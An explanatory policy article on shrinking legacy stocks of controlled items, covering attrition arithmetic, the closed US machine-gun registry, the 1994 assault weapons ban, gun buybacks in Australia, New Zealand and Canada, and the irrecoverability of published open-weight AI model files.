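# Legacy stocks in arms and technology control: grandfathering, buybacks, amnesties and attrition

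## Legacy stocks and the ways to reduce them

A legacy stock consists of the items already in circulation when a restriction on them takes effect. Governments that restrict a dangerous item usually begin with its future supply, banning its manufacture, import or sale from a set date. Such a ban does nothing by itself about the items people already hold. This problem has arisen with machine guns, civilian rifles, weapons looted from army depots, chemical munitions, ozone-depleting refrigerants, encryption software and design files for printable guns, and it now arises with AI models that anyone may download.

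The American ban on assault weapons left a large legacy stock. In 1994 Congress banned, for ten years, certain semi-automatic guns with military-style features and most magazines holding more than ten rounds, but it exempted everything made before 13 September of that year. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, put the number of exempt guns at more than 1.5 million, and industry sources put the number of exempt magazines at 25 million. Importers brought in another 4.7 million pre-ban magazines between 1995 and 2000. The share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by 17% to 72%, depending on the city. But in Baltimore, Milwaukee, Louisville and Anchorage, criminals used other guns with large magazines as often as before, or more often, through at least the late 1990s. Koper and colleagues concluded that exempting millions of items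 meant the law could take effect "only gradually". This left it little time to work before it expired.

### What a state can do about existing items

The least demanding option is to leave present owners alone. Grandfathering lets existing items or owners continue under the old rules while new ones face restrictions. A closed registry is a stricter form of grandfathering in which the state lists the lawful existing items and adds no new ones, so any unlisted item is illegal. In both cases the state waits for attrition, in which a stock shrinks through wear, loss, decay or disuse rather than collection.

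Other strategies collect the items from their owners. In a buyback, the state pays people for items they hand in. The scheme may be voluntary or combined with a ban on keeping the items. UN CASA's *Collection of illicit and unwanted small arms and light weapons* (2012), a standard from the United Nations' coordinating body on small arms, recommends compensation at market rates when a new law requires people to give up guns they acquired lawfully. It is more cautious about cash in other cases, since an owner may hand in a broken gun and spend the money on a better one.

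An amnesty is a period in which people may surrender or register an illegal item without being prosecuted for having held it. It should cover only possession, so a robbery committed with a surrendered gun can still be prosecuted. UN CASA expects an amnesty to work best when owners believe the police will enforce the law strictly once it ends. The deadline seems to matter a good deal, since about two thirds of the items collected tend to arrive in the last third of a collection programme.

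Recovery of stolen stock means getting back items that people took from state depots, often while public order was collapsing. The state has a clear claim to these items but may have little idea who holds them. Verified destruction means destroying declared items while inspectors watch and check both the declaration and the result. It requires a holder, usually a government, that is willing to declare what it has.

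A state can also leave items with their owners and use control of complements or substitution. A complement is something an item needs in order to work, such as ammunition for a gun. Control of complements means restricting their supply so that the item becomes useless or costly to use. Ammunition is also a consumable, a complement that gets used up, so even a well-supplied owner eventually needs more. Substitution means making a safer or better alternative available so that owners no longer want the old item and give it up.

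### The arithmetic of a shrinking stock

All of these strategies act on one or more terms of a simple piece of bookkeeping:

next year's stock = this year's stock + inflow − removals − attrition

Inflow is everything that enters the stock through manufacture, import, conversion or copying. Removals are items that people deliberately take out of it. A ban on manufacture and import limits inflow, and a buyback increases removals. Under grandfathering, the existing stock shrinks only through attrition.

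Suppose a ban succeeds completely, so that inflow is zero, and the state removes nothing. Suppose also that a constant fraction *d* of the stock disappears each year. After *n* years the stock is its starting size multiplied by (1 − *d*)ⁿ. It reaches half its starting size when *n* equals ln 2 divided by −ln(1 − *d*), and for small *d* that is very nearly

half-life ≈ ln 2 / *d* ≈ 0.69 / *d*

A stock that loses 5% a year halves in about 14 years. At 1% a year, it takes 69 years to halve and about 460 years to shrink to a hundredth of its size.

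For guns the lower figure is probably closer, although nobody has measured the rate. The Trace (2023), an American news outlet that covers gun violence, reported that the usual 1% came from Philip Cook, a Duke University economist who surveyed gun owners in the early 1990s. Cook needed a number to subtract for guns that had broken, left the country illegally or ended up in police hands. He thought the true rate was above zero but unlikely to be as high as 5%, so he chose 1% as a conservative "what if" figure. The resulting total agreed with what the owners in his survey reported. His rate also counts some removals as attrition, because guns that the police confiscate and destroy are strictly removals.

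Manufacturers and importers have supplied more than 465 million guns to the American market since 1899. The Trace applied Cook's annual loss rate of 1% to every year from 1946 and estimated that about 112 million of those guns had left the stock and some 352 million remained. At that rate, the stock loses about 3.5 million guns a year. In 2020, American factories made 11 million guns and importers brought in 6.8 million, about five times that loss. With a constant inflow, the stock eventually levels off at the inflow divided by the loss rate, *d*. An inflow of 14 million a year (roughly the average for 2016 to 2020) and a loss rate of 1% put that level at 1.4 billion guns. The stock of a durable item may therefore keep growing for generations if its inflow is slowed but not nearly stopped.

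Household surveys also suggest that attrition is low. In *The Number and Type of Private Firearms in the United States*, Berrigan, Azrael and Miller (2022) estimated that American adults owned 265 million guns in 2015 and 326 million in 2019. The increase, about 15 million a year, is as large as the whole recorded inflow, which would mean there was no attrition. Sampling error is a more likely explanation, and the production records are also incomplete, since some makers fail to report and home-built guns mostly go uncounted. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think that a 1% attrition rate is too low.

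The formula also applies to chemicals. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting substances, a bank is the quantity of a controlled chemical still held in equipment, foams and stores. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* starts from the fact that old air conditioners and foams can keep leaking after global production has stopped. To project emissions after 2010, *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* assumes that a constant fraction of the bank escapes each year and that no new production adds to it, which is equivalent to the half-life model. Unlike a gun, which is harmless once it has rusted, a refrigerant does its damage by escaping from the stock, so waiting for attrition means accepting the harm.

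### Why the loss rate moves

Treating *d* as constant is a simplification, because the choice of strategy can change it. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) covers rules that treat cars, power plants and other equipment differently by date of entry. Lawmakers have understandable reasons to like such rules. Building a cleaner new plant is often cheaper, at least in the short run, than refitting an old one, and changing the terms for people who have already invested looks unfair. Present owners also know who they are and can organise politically, while the future buyers who will bear the cost do not yet form a group.

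A rule that binds only new machines gives owners a reason to keep old ones longer. In the simple model that Stavins uses, maintenance costs rise as a machine ages, and a competitive firm runs the machine until a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. The rule makes new machines more expensive, so firms buy them only if each machine earns more, and those higher earnings make an old machine worth maintaining for longer. Similarly, owners scrap a car when the repair bill exceeds the difference between its market value and its scrap value. More expensive new cars push up the price of used ones, so fewer used cars are scrapped. In some cases, a stricter standard for new equipment can even raise total pollution for a while.

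A ban on all new items with an exemption for old ones is the extreme case of such a rule, because no new item can be lawfully bought at any price. Owners would probably repair and store the old ones with unusual care. If that care halved the annual loss rate from 1% to 0.5%, the half-life of the stock would rise from 69 years to about 139. The strength of this effect for weapons has to be measured, and the evidence Stavins reviews comes from pollution control.

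The rate of removal also varies over time. UN CASA warns that people who keep a gun for safety or status are unlikely to give it up until they can get that safety or status another way. A first round of collection therefore tends to bring in the guns their owners cared about least. The remaining guns are harder to collect and may well be the ones that matter most.

### Copyable stocks

The discussion so far assumes that items do not return once they are removed. If a state removes 99% of a stock of 1,000 guns, which most governments would consider a major success, ten guns remain, and the stock will not grow unless somebody makes or smuggles in more.

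Now take 1,000 copies of a file, and suppose the state removes each one with an independent probability of 99%. The expected number of survivors is again ten. But in a copyable stock like this one, any surviving copy can restore the whole, so the state needs to know the probability that no copy survives. That is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, roughly one chance in 23,000. For even odds of clearing all 1,000 copies, the state would have to remove each with a probability of about 99.93%.

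New copies of a file are made from existing ones, so the stock can recover by copying unless every copy is eliminated. A ban on gun-making closes factories, which are few and visible, but anyone who holds a file can copy it at almost no cost. If ten surviving copies doubled in number every month, there would be more than 1,000 again after seven months.

Treating the removal of each copy as independent is a simplification that can mislead in either direction. If all 1,000 copies sit on one company's servers, a single order may delete them all, and the chance of complete removal is then near 99%. If 990 holders comply at once and the other ten each have an even chance of hiding their copy successfully, the probability of finding all ten copies is still only about 0.1%. The second case seems more realistic once a file has spread to people who dislike the restriction and live under different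 governments.

AI models are the newest stock of this kind. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training and stored as files, that determine how it behaves. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, some developers keep the weights to themselves and let users send requests over the internet, while others publish them. A model whose weights anyone may download and run is called an open-weight model. Users can run inference, the process of producing output from a trained model, on their own or rented machines, where the developer cannot see their requests. Large models still need a complement, since they tend to run on the chips of commercial data centres. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but copying the weights costs almost nothing, and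 published weights cannot be recalled. NTIA therefore judged that any restriction on publishing weights would work best on models that developers have not yet widely released. Such a restriction would not reduce the stock of models already released.

### What counts as success

Whether ten remaining guns or one remaining file counts as failure depends on the regime's aim. A regime may aim to eliminate every item. This makes sense where a single item could kill a great many people, but it is very demanding, because somebody has to establish the size of the original stock and then show that nothing is left. Attrition at 1% a year is too slow to achieve this. The calculation above nearly rules out eliminating a file that has many scattered holders.

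A regime may instead aim to keep an item away from most people, especially those most likely to misuse it. The total stock is then a poor measure of success. The share of American gun crimes involving assault weapons fell after the 1994 ban, even though the 1.5 million exempt guns remained legal to own. Koper and colleagues also thought that these guns might lose their value and novelty if the ban were lifted, and that some owners would then sell them through undocumented second-hand channels to more dangerous buyers. On that view, a grandfathered gun does little damage as long as it is valuable enough for a collector to keep. Files are harder to confine because an owner can give away a copy and still have the original. Even so, removing 990 of 1,000 copies may prevent a casual searcher who looks only in the obvious places from finding one.

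The remaining option is to accept that the items exist and try to limit the harm they cause. UN CASA goes partway towards this by saying that a collection programme should be judged by how much it makes a community more resilient against conflict, as well as by the number of weapons it brings in. For AI, Bengio and colleagues describe resilience as the ability of societies to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. One of their examples is screening at companies that make DNA to order, so that staff can catch a dangerous genetic sequence before anyone produces it, whichever model helped to design it. Such a defence suits a stock that can be copied, because it does not depend on finding the copies. However, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well most such measures work against harms from AI.

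## Registered machine guns in the United States since 1986

Since 19 May 1986, American civilians have been able to buy only machine guns that somebody lawfully possessed before that date. The federal list of these guns is therefore a closed registry, with no lawful inflow to obscure the effect of attrition. Its records suggest that attrition shrinks the stock very slowly, but they are too poor to give a precise rate.

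### From a tax to a closed registry

The National Firearms Act of 1934 (NFA) did not ban machine guns but required owners to register them, along with silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and taxed most sales and transfers at $200. According to *National Firearms Act*, a short history by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which keeps the registry, Congress considered $200 severe enough to discourage or end the trade. The tax never rose with inflation, but it still deterred buyers in the 1980s, when some submachine guns cost less than the tax.

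Existing owners had 60 days to register, free of charge and without fingerprints or photographs. Eric Larson, a researcher who has testified to Congress about errors in the registry, found that officials kept accepting late registrations for many years. But federal officials could pass registration details to the states, so an owner who registered a gun that state law prohibited was giving evidence against himself. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination was a valid defence to a charge of possessing an unregistered weapon. According to ATF, the ruling made the 1934 Act "virtually unenforceable".

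Congress amended the Act later that year to bar prosecutors from using registration papers as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offences. It also opened an amnesty from 2 November to 1 December 1968. Owners registered about 65,000 weapons that month, according to Larson. This figure covers every type of NFA weapon, so the number of machine guns was smaller. From 2 December, an unregistered weapon was contraband that its owner could surrender but no longer register.

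The amnesty probably missed most of the guns it was meant for. Dan Shea, who has campaigned for a second amnesty in the collectors' magazine *Small Arms Review*, cites an ATF estimate from the time that ten machine guns went unregistered for every one registered. The estimate is second-hand and was forty years old when he cited it, but his reasons for the poor response are believable. The amnesty was short and badly advertised, and many owners feared that registration would lead to confiscation. UN CASA's advice to enforce the law strictly after an amnesty assumes that owners have heard of the amnesty. Here, strict enforcement gave those who had missed it a reason to keep their guns hidden, and Shea believes many are still in attics.

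The final step was the Hughes Amendment, a provision of the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986. It prohibits anyone from transferring or possessing a machine gun, with exceptions for government bodies and for guns lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986. Frank Iannamico, another *Small Arms Review* writer, describes manufacturers working overtime before the deadline to make and register guns, as well as separate parts that the law treats as machine guns. The advance notice therefore increased the number of machine guns that the law would exempt.

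A civilian can still buy one of the exempt guns, but ATF must approve the transfer first. According to Everytown, Brady and Giffords (2026), three gun-control groups, the application requires details of the gun, the applicant's name, address, fingerprints and photograph, and a background check.

### Which guns the registry counts

Only a minority of the machine guns in the federal registry are available to civilians, and collectors call these "transferable". Dealers hold others as samples. Samples registered before May 1986 can go only to other dealers, while those made since then are for demonstration to police forces and other government customers. A trade association obtained separate counts for February 2016 through a freedom-of-information request. Jeff Folloder reported them as 175,977 transferable guns, 17,020 older dealer samples and 297,667 newer ones.

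ATF's *Data & Statistics* gives a total of about 2,382,403 registered machine guns for June 2025, of which about 234,718, or one in ten, were transferable. The total includes guns belonging to government bodies and manufacturers, exported guns still on the registry, and war trophies that no longer fire. The total is so large partly because the 1986 law did not stop production for official customers. ATF's *Firearm Commerce Updates and New Analysis* records that licensed companies made 205,128 machine guns in 2008, more than the transferable stock as ATF then counted it. By 2023 the annual figure had fallen to 25,310.

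### How fast the transferable stock shrinks

ATF had also counted the transferable guns in November 2007, after an audit of the registry. John Brown, writing for the same trade association in 2010, gave the result as 182,619. The stock therefore fell by 6,642 guns over the next eight and a quarter years, or about 800 a year. The annual loss rate *d* follows from the formula for a stock without inflow:

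(1 − *d*)^8.25 = 175,977 / 182,619 ≈ 0.964, so *d* ≈ 0.45%

At that rate, the half-life is about 154 years, and around 115,000 of the guns would still be on the list a century after the 2007 count. The rate is less than half the 1% that Philip Cook assumed for American guns in general.

Two other figures make this result less certain. Brown mentions an estimate of roughly 250,000 transferable guns in May 1986, which would imply a much faster early decline. ATF's count for June 2025 is 58,741 higher than its 2016 count, although a closed registry should not grow.

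| Period | Transferable guns at start and end | Implied loss per year | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1986 to November 2007 | about 250,000 to 182,619 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| November 2007 to February 2016 | 182,619 to 175,977 | 0.45% | 154 years |
| February 2016 to June 2025 | 175,977 to 234,718 | none (a rise of 33%) | none |
| May 1986 to June 2025 | about 250,000 to 234,718 | 0.16% | about 430 years |

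A change in how ATF searched its records is a more likely explanation for the rise than a secret influx of nearly 59,000 guns. ATF designed the registry to check whether a particular person had registered a particular gun, and warns that it cannot count a type of weapon with "pinpoint precision". *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes software faults that could distort a count in either direction. Searches could miss older records with empty fields, and the system sometimes created two records for one weapon. Of the 299 ATF inspectors who answered the Inspector General's survey, 139 found a mismatch between the registry and a dealer's inventory always or most of the time. The errors seem to have done owners little legal harm, since the Inspector General found no case of a wrongful prosecution or seizure.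 But a 2% error in either the 2007 or the 2016 count would equal about half the decline between those years.

Even a perfect list would not measure physical attrition, because a gun that rusts away in a cellar stays on the list until somebody reports it. Larson cites an official estimate that more than 100,000 NFA weapons of all types had registered owners who were dead, and nobody knows how many of those weapons still exist. Some losses on the list are also deliberate removals rather than attrition. Brown describes a widow who asked ATF to collect and destroy her late husband's nearly 100 machine guns, equal to an eighth of the average annual loss.

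Records from the 1968 amnesty are similarly ambiguous. In 1996 the registry held 57,223 of the original 65,000 or so weapons, a decline of a little under 0.5% a year. That is close to the rate for 2007 to 2016, but ATF had removed some of the missing weapons from the registry as collectors' items, and their owners still had them. By 1998 the number had risen by 15, perhaps because owners produced valid papers for guns that ATF had lost track of.

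The estimates therefore vary widely, and the 0.45% rate is only as reliable as the two counts used to calculate it. But even at the fastest rate of decline in the table, more than half the 1986 stock remains after forty years.

### Scarcity, prices and care

Prices for transferable guns doubled overnight when the registry closed. Iannamico recalls that a Colt M16A1, a military rifle capable of automatic fire, cost about $500 in the mid-1980s and $2,100 new in 1992. In April 2026, a transferable M16 from a less sought-after maker sold for $29,500 on an online marketplace (GunBroker, 2026), roughly a twentyfold rise since 1984 after adjusting for inflation.

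The freeze explains only part of the price increase. After the initial jump, prices rose only modestly for some years, and Iannamico attributes the later surge mostly to the internet, where many Americans learned that they could legally own a machine gun. Films also made some models fashionable. But because the freeze had fixed the supply, factories could not meet the new demand by making more guns, and prices rose instead.

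Much of the price of a registered machine gun is for its registration. Rock Island Auction sold a registered but unfinished metal tube for $3,163 in 2011, and it mentions a price of $37,000 for a small registered part that converts a rifle to automatic fire. Iannamico remembers advertisements for such parts at $29 in the 1980s.

Owners have good reason to repair a gun worth $29,500. Fortune (2018) described a dealer who buys machine guns from owners tired of looking after them, shows collectors and investors the price history, and sells them the guns. This trade moves guns from people who might let them decay to people with a financial reason to maintain them. As some guns fall apart, the rest become more valuable, which strengthens the reason to look after them. Brown made the same connection in 2010, when he urged every owner and estate to take "absolute care" of a supply that could only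 shrink.

This is the behaviour Stavins described for old cars and power plants. The slower loss after 2007 fits that account, but the 1986 estimate is too rough to prove it. High prices also give owners a financial stake in keeping the registry closed, and Shea felt he had to reassure collectors that a new amnesty would not ruin the value of their guns. Compulsory purchase would be expensive too. At an illustrative $20,000 each, the 175,977 guns counted in 2016 would cost about $3.5 billion.

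### Crime and conversion devices

Shea considers the old unregistered war trophies extremely unlikely to turn up in crimes, and registered guns seem even less likely to. A robber has little reason to pay $29,500, submit fingerprints and wait for federal approval when an ordinary pistol will do. However, this is an argument from incentives, and Shea is an advocate for collectors. Federal trafficking data do not show whether it is right. Of ATF's 432 investigations into trafficking in NFA weapons from 2017 to 2021, 221 involved machine guns, their parts or conversion devices, but ATF put all of these in one category, whether or not they were registered.

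Conversion devices, small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, are the main way around the freeze. Federal law treats each one as a machine gun even before anyone installs it. Some are made on home 3D printers, and street sellers offer them without a background check. News4JAX (2023), a Florida television station, reported ATF figures of 814 devices recovered from 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 from 2017 to 2021, an increase of 570%. An ATF spokesman said law enforcement agencies had reported the devices, while Everytown Research attributes the recoveries to ATF, so it is not quite clear whose seizures the figures cover.

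ATF publishes a separate series for conversion devices that police recovered and submitted for tracing. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* lists 658 in 2019, 148 in 2020, 1,542 in 2021, 2,924 in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. Few of these devices have a serial number, so tracing them means logging the recovery in ATF's system and seldom identifies a buyer. The two series cannot be combined, because police do not submit everything they recover. The tracing series is also not entirely consistent, since the figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to 8,740 devices, but another table in the same document lists only 6,296 traced machine guns, parts and conversion devices combined for those years.

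ATF thinks the increase reflects both more devices and police officers who have learned to recognise them. Federal officials have been teaching police what to look for, which could explain a good deal of the increase. The total is also small, equal to about 1% of the 515,121 guns that ATF received for tracing in 2023. But the devices traced in 2023 alone outnumber the average annual loss of transferable guns by about seven to one, and they include only those that police found and reported. Because conversion devices legally count as machine guns, the number of machine guns in private hands may well be rising while the registered stock declines. In September 2024 the Justice Department set up a task force on conversion devices.

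The freeze seems to have done fairly well at keeping registered guns in the hands of vetted owners but rather badly at keeping automatic fire from everyone else, because a cheap illegal conversion part gives a criminal much of what an expensive registered gun would.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes have loosened the rules around the closed registry without reopening it to new civilian machine guns. Since 1 January 2026, the federal tax has been zero for silencers and short-barrelled guns, but it remains $200 for machine guns. Silencers must be registered under the same Act as machine guns, but owners can still register new ones. American companies made 5,001 silencers in 2000 and 480,281 in 2021, and ATF (2026) counted nearly 7.5 million on the registry. Registration alone evidently does not limit a stock, and the important difference for machine guns is that Congress closed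 the registry to new civilian ones.

In May 2026, ATF's *Transferring Machine Guns Between Qualified Licensees* proposed making dealer samples easier to obtain. A dealer would still need a letter from a government body asking for a demonstration, and ATF would still confirm that the request was genuine. The dealer would no longer have to show why he needed several guns of one model, or that he could supply more if the customer placed an order. ATF concedes that unscrupulous dealers or police officers can misuse the procedure, but argues that the statute does not require an in-depth look at why a government body wants to see a gun.

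Another proposal, in July, would make it easier to register weapons that manufacturers made for a government contract that no longer covers them. California Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in several other states oppose it, and count it among about three dozen proposals to overhaul federal gun regulation. Both proposals would change regulations, but the 1986 cut-off is in a statute. A new amnesty could in theory add old guns to the registry, because the 1968 law allows further amnesties of up to 90 days each. Some lawyers think the 1986 ban overrode that power. Shea disagrees because Congress did not repeal the power.

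### Magazines without a registry

The 1994 ban on assault weapons and large magazines used a looser form of grandfathering. Congress exempted magazines by date of manufacture and kept no list of the exempt ones, so magazines made abroad before the cut-off could still be imported lawfully. The stock of machine guns could not grow this way, because a 1968 law had already banned imports of complete guns except as dealer samples.

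Koper and colleagues collected import figures showing that 4.7 million old magazines arrived from 1995 to 2000, equal to 19% of the original 25 million, or about 3% a year. The stock would have grown unless owners lost or wore out more than 3% of it each year. At an attrition rate of 1% a year, it would have reached about 28 million by the end of 2000. The largest shipments came in 1999, five years after the ban began. Koper and colleagues concluded that the ban might not work in the near future unless the government also restricted these imports.

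The magazine ban was the more important half of the law. Before it took effect, guns with large magazines made up 14% to 26% of the guns used in crime, while most studies put assault weapons at about 2%. About 18% of all civilian guns had a large magazine in 1994, so the exemption covered a common accessory. Even without imports, attrition of 1% a year would have removed less than a tenth of the stock over the ban's ten years.

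## Gun buybacks in Australia, New Zealand and Canada

A buyback combined with a ban can shrink a stock much faster than the closed registry for American machine guns does. Australians handed in 643,726 prohibited guns in 1996 and 1997, and estimates of their share of the target stock range from 40% to 80%. At a loss rate of 1% a year, attrition would have taken between 51 and 160 years to remove the same share. New Zealand and Canada have since tried buybacks, but neither government knew how many guns it was trying to buy, so their success is hard to judge.

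### Australia after Port Arthur

On 28 April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. Australia's states make their own gun laws and the federal government controls only imports, so a national ban needed every state's consent. Tasmania and Queensland had refused for years. Alpers and Ghazarian, in *The ‘perfect storm’ of gun control*, describe how Prime Minister John Howard secured the states' consent within twelve days. He had a plan ready because officials and police ministers had been drafting uniform laws since the mid-1980s. He also let the states know that if they held out, he would call a referendum to take away their power over guns. With public approval at 90% to 95%, he expected to win it.

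On 10 May all the governments agreed to ban pump-action shotguns as well as self-loading rifles and shotguns, which load the next round automatically after each shot. Farmers and some other occupational users could still apply for certain banned types. The states also agreed to register every gun and to license only people with a genuine reason for owning one, which could not be self-protection.

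Federal officials then drew up a price list, with advice from government valuers, so that all the states would pay the same prices. A one-off rise of 0.2 percentage points in the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps fund public health care, paid for the scheme. Most states accepted guns from 1 October 1996 to 30 September 1997, and the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) records that most owners were satisfied with their compensation. Compensation and legal protection ended together, so owners gained nothing by waiting. From 1 October 1997, anyone who still had a prohibited gun risked a heavy fine or prison.

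Published costs for Australia's buyback differ because they cover different things. Alpers and Ghazarian give A$500 million, which is roughly what the levy was meant to raise. The auditors found that owners received about A$304 million, or around A$475 a gun. Running the scheme cost the states another A$57 million and publicity cost about A$4 million, bringing the total to A$365 million. That total was incomplete because officials had settled hardly any of the compensation claims that 480 gun dealers had made for lost business.

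Sources also differ on the number of guns. The auditors rounded it to 640,000, while Alpers and Ghazarian give 659,940. Some of the difference probably comes from which guns each total includes. *Gun Control in Tasmania* (Blake 2005), for example, gives 34,564 for that state but counts only types that the new law had made illegal. Across the country, people also brought in weapons that their states had banned before 1996, along with large quantities of spare parts. Nobody had planned for these, but a federal office told the states to pay for them, without legal authority, and at least A$7.5 million went on items that did not qualify. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon. The auditors pointed out that the government could have offered these owners the amnesty without payment.

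The estimated share of prohibited guns that the buyback collected ranges widely, from 40% to 80%, because some states had not required owners to register most guns. At those shares, Australians would have had between 800,000 and 1.6 million prohibited guns before the buyback and between 160,000 and 970,000 after it.

### The dispute over deaths

Gun deaths in Australia fell from 2.9 per 100,000 people in 1996 to 0.9 in 2016, according to InDaily's *Did government gun buybacks reduce the number of gun deaths in Australia?* (2017). But they had already been falling for several years before the new laws, and researchers disagree about how much they would have fallen without those laws. Alpers and Ghazarian collect the main statistical results.

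Chapman and colleagues (2006) found that total gun deaths, gun homicides and gun suicides all fell at least twice as fast after the reforms as before. Baker and McPhedran (2006), who worked for pro-gun groups, looked at much the same data and concluded that the reforms had no influence on gun homicide. Ten years later, with data up to 2013, Chapman and colleagues were more cautious. Gun deaths had still fallen faster after the reforms than before, but suicides and homicides without guns had fallen by even more. A gun law can hardly explain the decline in deaths without guns, so something else was probably reducing violent deaths in general. They concluded that nobody could determine whether the reforms had caused the fall in gun deaths.

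Leigh and Neill (2010) tried to avoid this problem by comparing states. If removing guns saves lives, deaths should fall most where owners handed in the most guns per head. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80% and saved 200 lives and A$695 million a year. On those figures, it paid for itself within a year. However, Australia has only eight states and territories, so one or two unusual ones can sway the result. The places that returned the most guns may also be those whose other gun laws changed most. In Tasmania, for example, a person without a licence could get a military-style rifle before 1996.

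Lee and Suardi (2010) looked for a sudden break in the long-run series of gun deaths around the time of the reforms and found no large effect on homicide or suicide. This kind of test detects abrupt changes well but can miss gradual ones, especially when deaths are already falling.

Reuter and Mouzos (2003) doubted that the scheme could reveal much about buybacks and violent crime, even though Australia had seemed a good place for a test because it had no gun factories of its own and no land borders. The guns it bought were of a low-risk type, whereas American buybacks aim at riskier ones. Most gun deaths in Australia were also suicides rather than crimes (77% in 2016).

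The evidence on mass shootings is more striking. In the 15 years before the reforms, Australia had 14 shootings that killed five or more victims. In the next 20 years it had no mass public shootings, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier rate. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large, even allowing for copycat attacks.

Still, this evidence does not isolate the effect of the buyback, because the ban, the payments, the registration rules and the stricter licences all came in nationwide within about a year of each other. The data can show that something changed after 1996, and deaths that didn't involve guns give some idea of what would have happened without the reforms. But it remains unclear from these data whether a ban without compensation would have done as well, or how much depended on the licensing rules.

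### How the Australian stock refilled

Australians now own about 4.1 million guns, more than before Port Arthur. Alpers and Ghazarian estimate that the authorities destroyed at least a million guns, a third of the national stock, between 1996 and 2015. That total includes 68,727 handguns from a second buyback in 2003. The estimate implies a stock of roughly three million. If the stock was about that size in 1996, it has grown by some 60,000 guns a year since the first buyback ended.

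The reforms had cut off the supply of new rapid-fire rifles and shotguns but not of other guns. An owner could hand in a semi-automatic rifle and spend the money on a bolt-action one, which the shooter has to reload by hand between shots. Importers kept supplying the permitted types, so most of the new guns are probably slower to fire than those the state destroyed. This is a gain for a policy aimed at preventing massacres, but the policy did not leave Australia with fewer guns.

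Australia has more guns than it did in 1996, but its population has grown from about 18 million to about 28 million, so there are now roughly 15 guns for every 100 people, compared with 16 then. The share of households with a gun may have fallen further, because many owners have several. In New South Wales, the most populous state, about one person in 33 has a gun licence. The Point's *NSW to reduce gun numbers with buyback* (2026) puts the number of registered guns there at 1.16 million, or four or five for each licence holder.

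When a collector buys a tenth gun, the number of guns per person rises but the number of armed households does not. The number of armed households is probably the better guide to suicide risk, since one gun within reach is enough. The total number of guns matters more for theft, because a burglar who opens a gun safe can take everything in it.

### New South Wales tries again

In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of them legally owned six guns. New South Wales responded by limiting recreational hunters to four guns each, and farmers and sport shooters generally to ten. A buyback of surplus guns opened on 2 November 2026 and will run for 12 months.

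The federal government had wanted a national scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reported that the plan stalled because governments disagreed about who would pay and how it should work. In 1996 the federal government had paid for both compensation and administration, but this time it asked the states to pay half. Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory, which all had conservative governments, declined. Western Australia had already run its own buyback in 2024. Only the Australian Capital Territory, the small district around Canberra, joined New South Wales.

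The state estimates that owners could return up to 274,000 guns. In the first month they handed in 1,949 and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026), which together make up 4% of the possible total. Limited capacity partly explains the slow start. Owners have to book, and in November only six police stations were taking guns and all their appointments were filled. Another 34 stations were due to join on 1 December. The prices also give some owners a reason to wait, since the first stage pays no more than A$1,000 a gun and a second stage in 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones.

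Owners also face little legal pressure so far. The limits already apply to new purchases, but existing owners do not yet have to give up any guns, according to UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*, a summary of Australian reporting. The state is still working out the exemptions, and the opposition has promised to abolish the limits for farmers and sport shooters if it wins office.

Perez (2026) reported in *None of them*, for a Sydney radio station, that the police minister, Yasmin Catley, believed none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime. She supports the scheme because a lawful gun can end up with somebody else. The state estimates that thieves take one legally owned gun a day. If the scheme removed all 274,000 surplus guns and thefts fell in proportion, thieves would take about 86 fewer guns a year. That is a modest return for a scheme that may cost hundreds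 of millions of dollars, though the figure excludes any effect on suicides or on attacks by lawful owners.

### New Zealand's unknown stock

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic guns less than four weeks later, and owners had until 20 December to hand them in for payment. The police held 605 collection events and also took in guns at dealers' shops and police stations. Owners could instead have an approved gunsmith modify a gun so that it was legal to keep. By February 2020 the police had counted 61,332 guns collected or modified.

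The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) judged that the police had run the scheme well. In a survey at 19 of the events, 93% of respondents were positive about the experience. The police expected compensation to total about NZ$120 million, within the NZ$150 million that Parliament had set aside. Administration was expected to cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly double the original estimate of NZ$18 million. Officials had based that estimate on limited information from Australia and completed it before they knew what the computer system would cost.

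But the Auditor-General could not say whether the scheme had given value for money, because nobody knew how many prohibited guns there had been. Police estimates ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000. The lowest was evidently too low, since owners handed in more than that. If the highest was right, about three quarters of the guns had not been handed in.

Economists who reviewed the estimates concluded that confidence in them would stay low even after a significant investment in better research. Import records did not use the same categories as the ban. An owner could also turn a legal gun into a prohibited one by changing a few parts, so the number of prohibited guns could change without anyone buying or selling one.

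### Canada's declarations and its moving deadline

Canada banned more than 1,500 models of what its government calls assault-style firearms in May 2020, and by March 2025 it had extended the list to more than 2,500. Individual owners could not apply for compensation until 19 January 2026. They had until 31 March to declare their guns, and then had to make an appointment to hand them over. CP24's *federal gun buyback program will likely miss mark* (2026) reports that 57,440 guns had been declared by 27 March. The total passed 67,000 by the deadline four days later.

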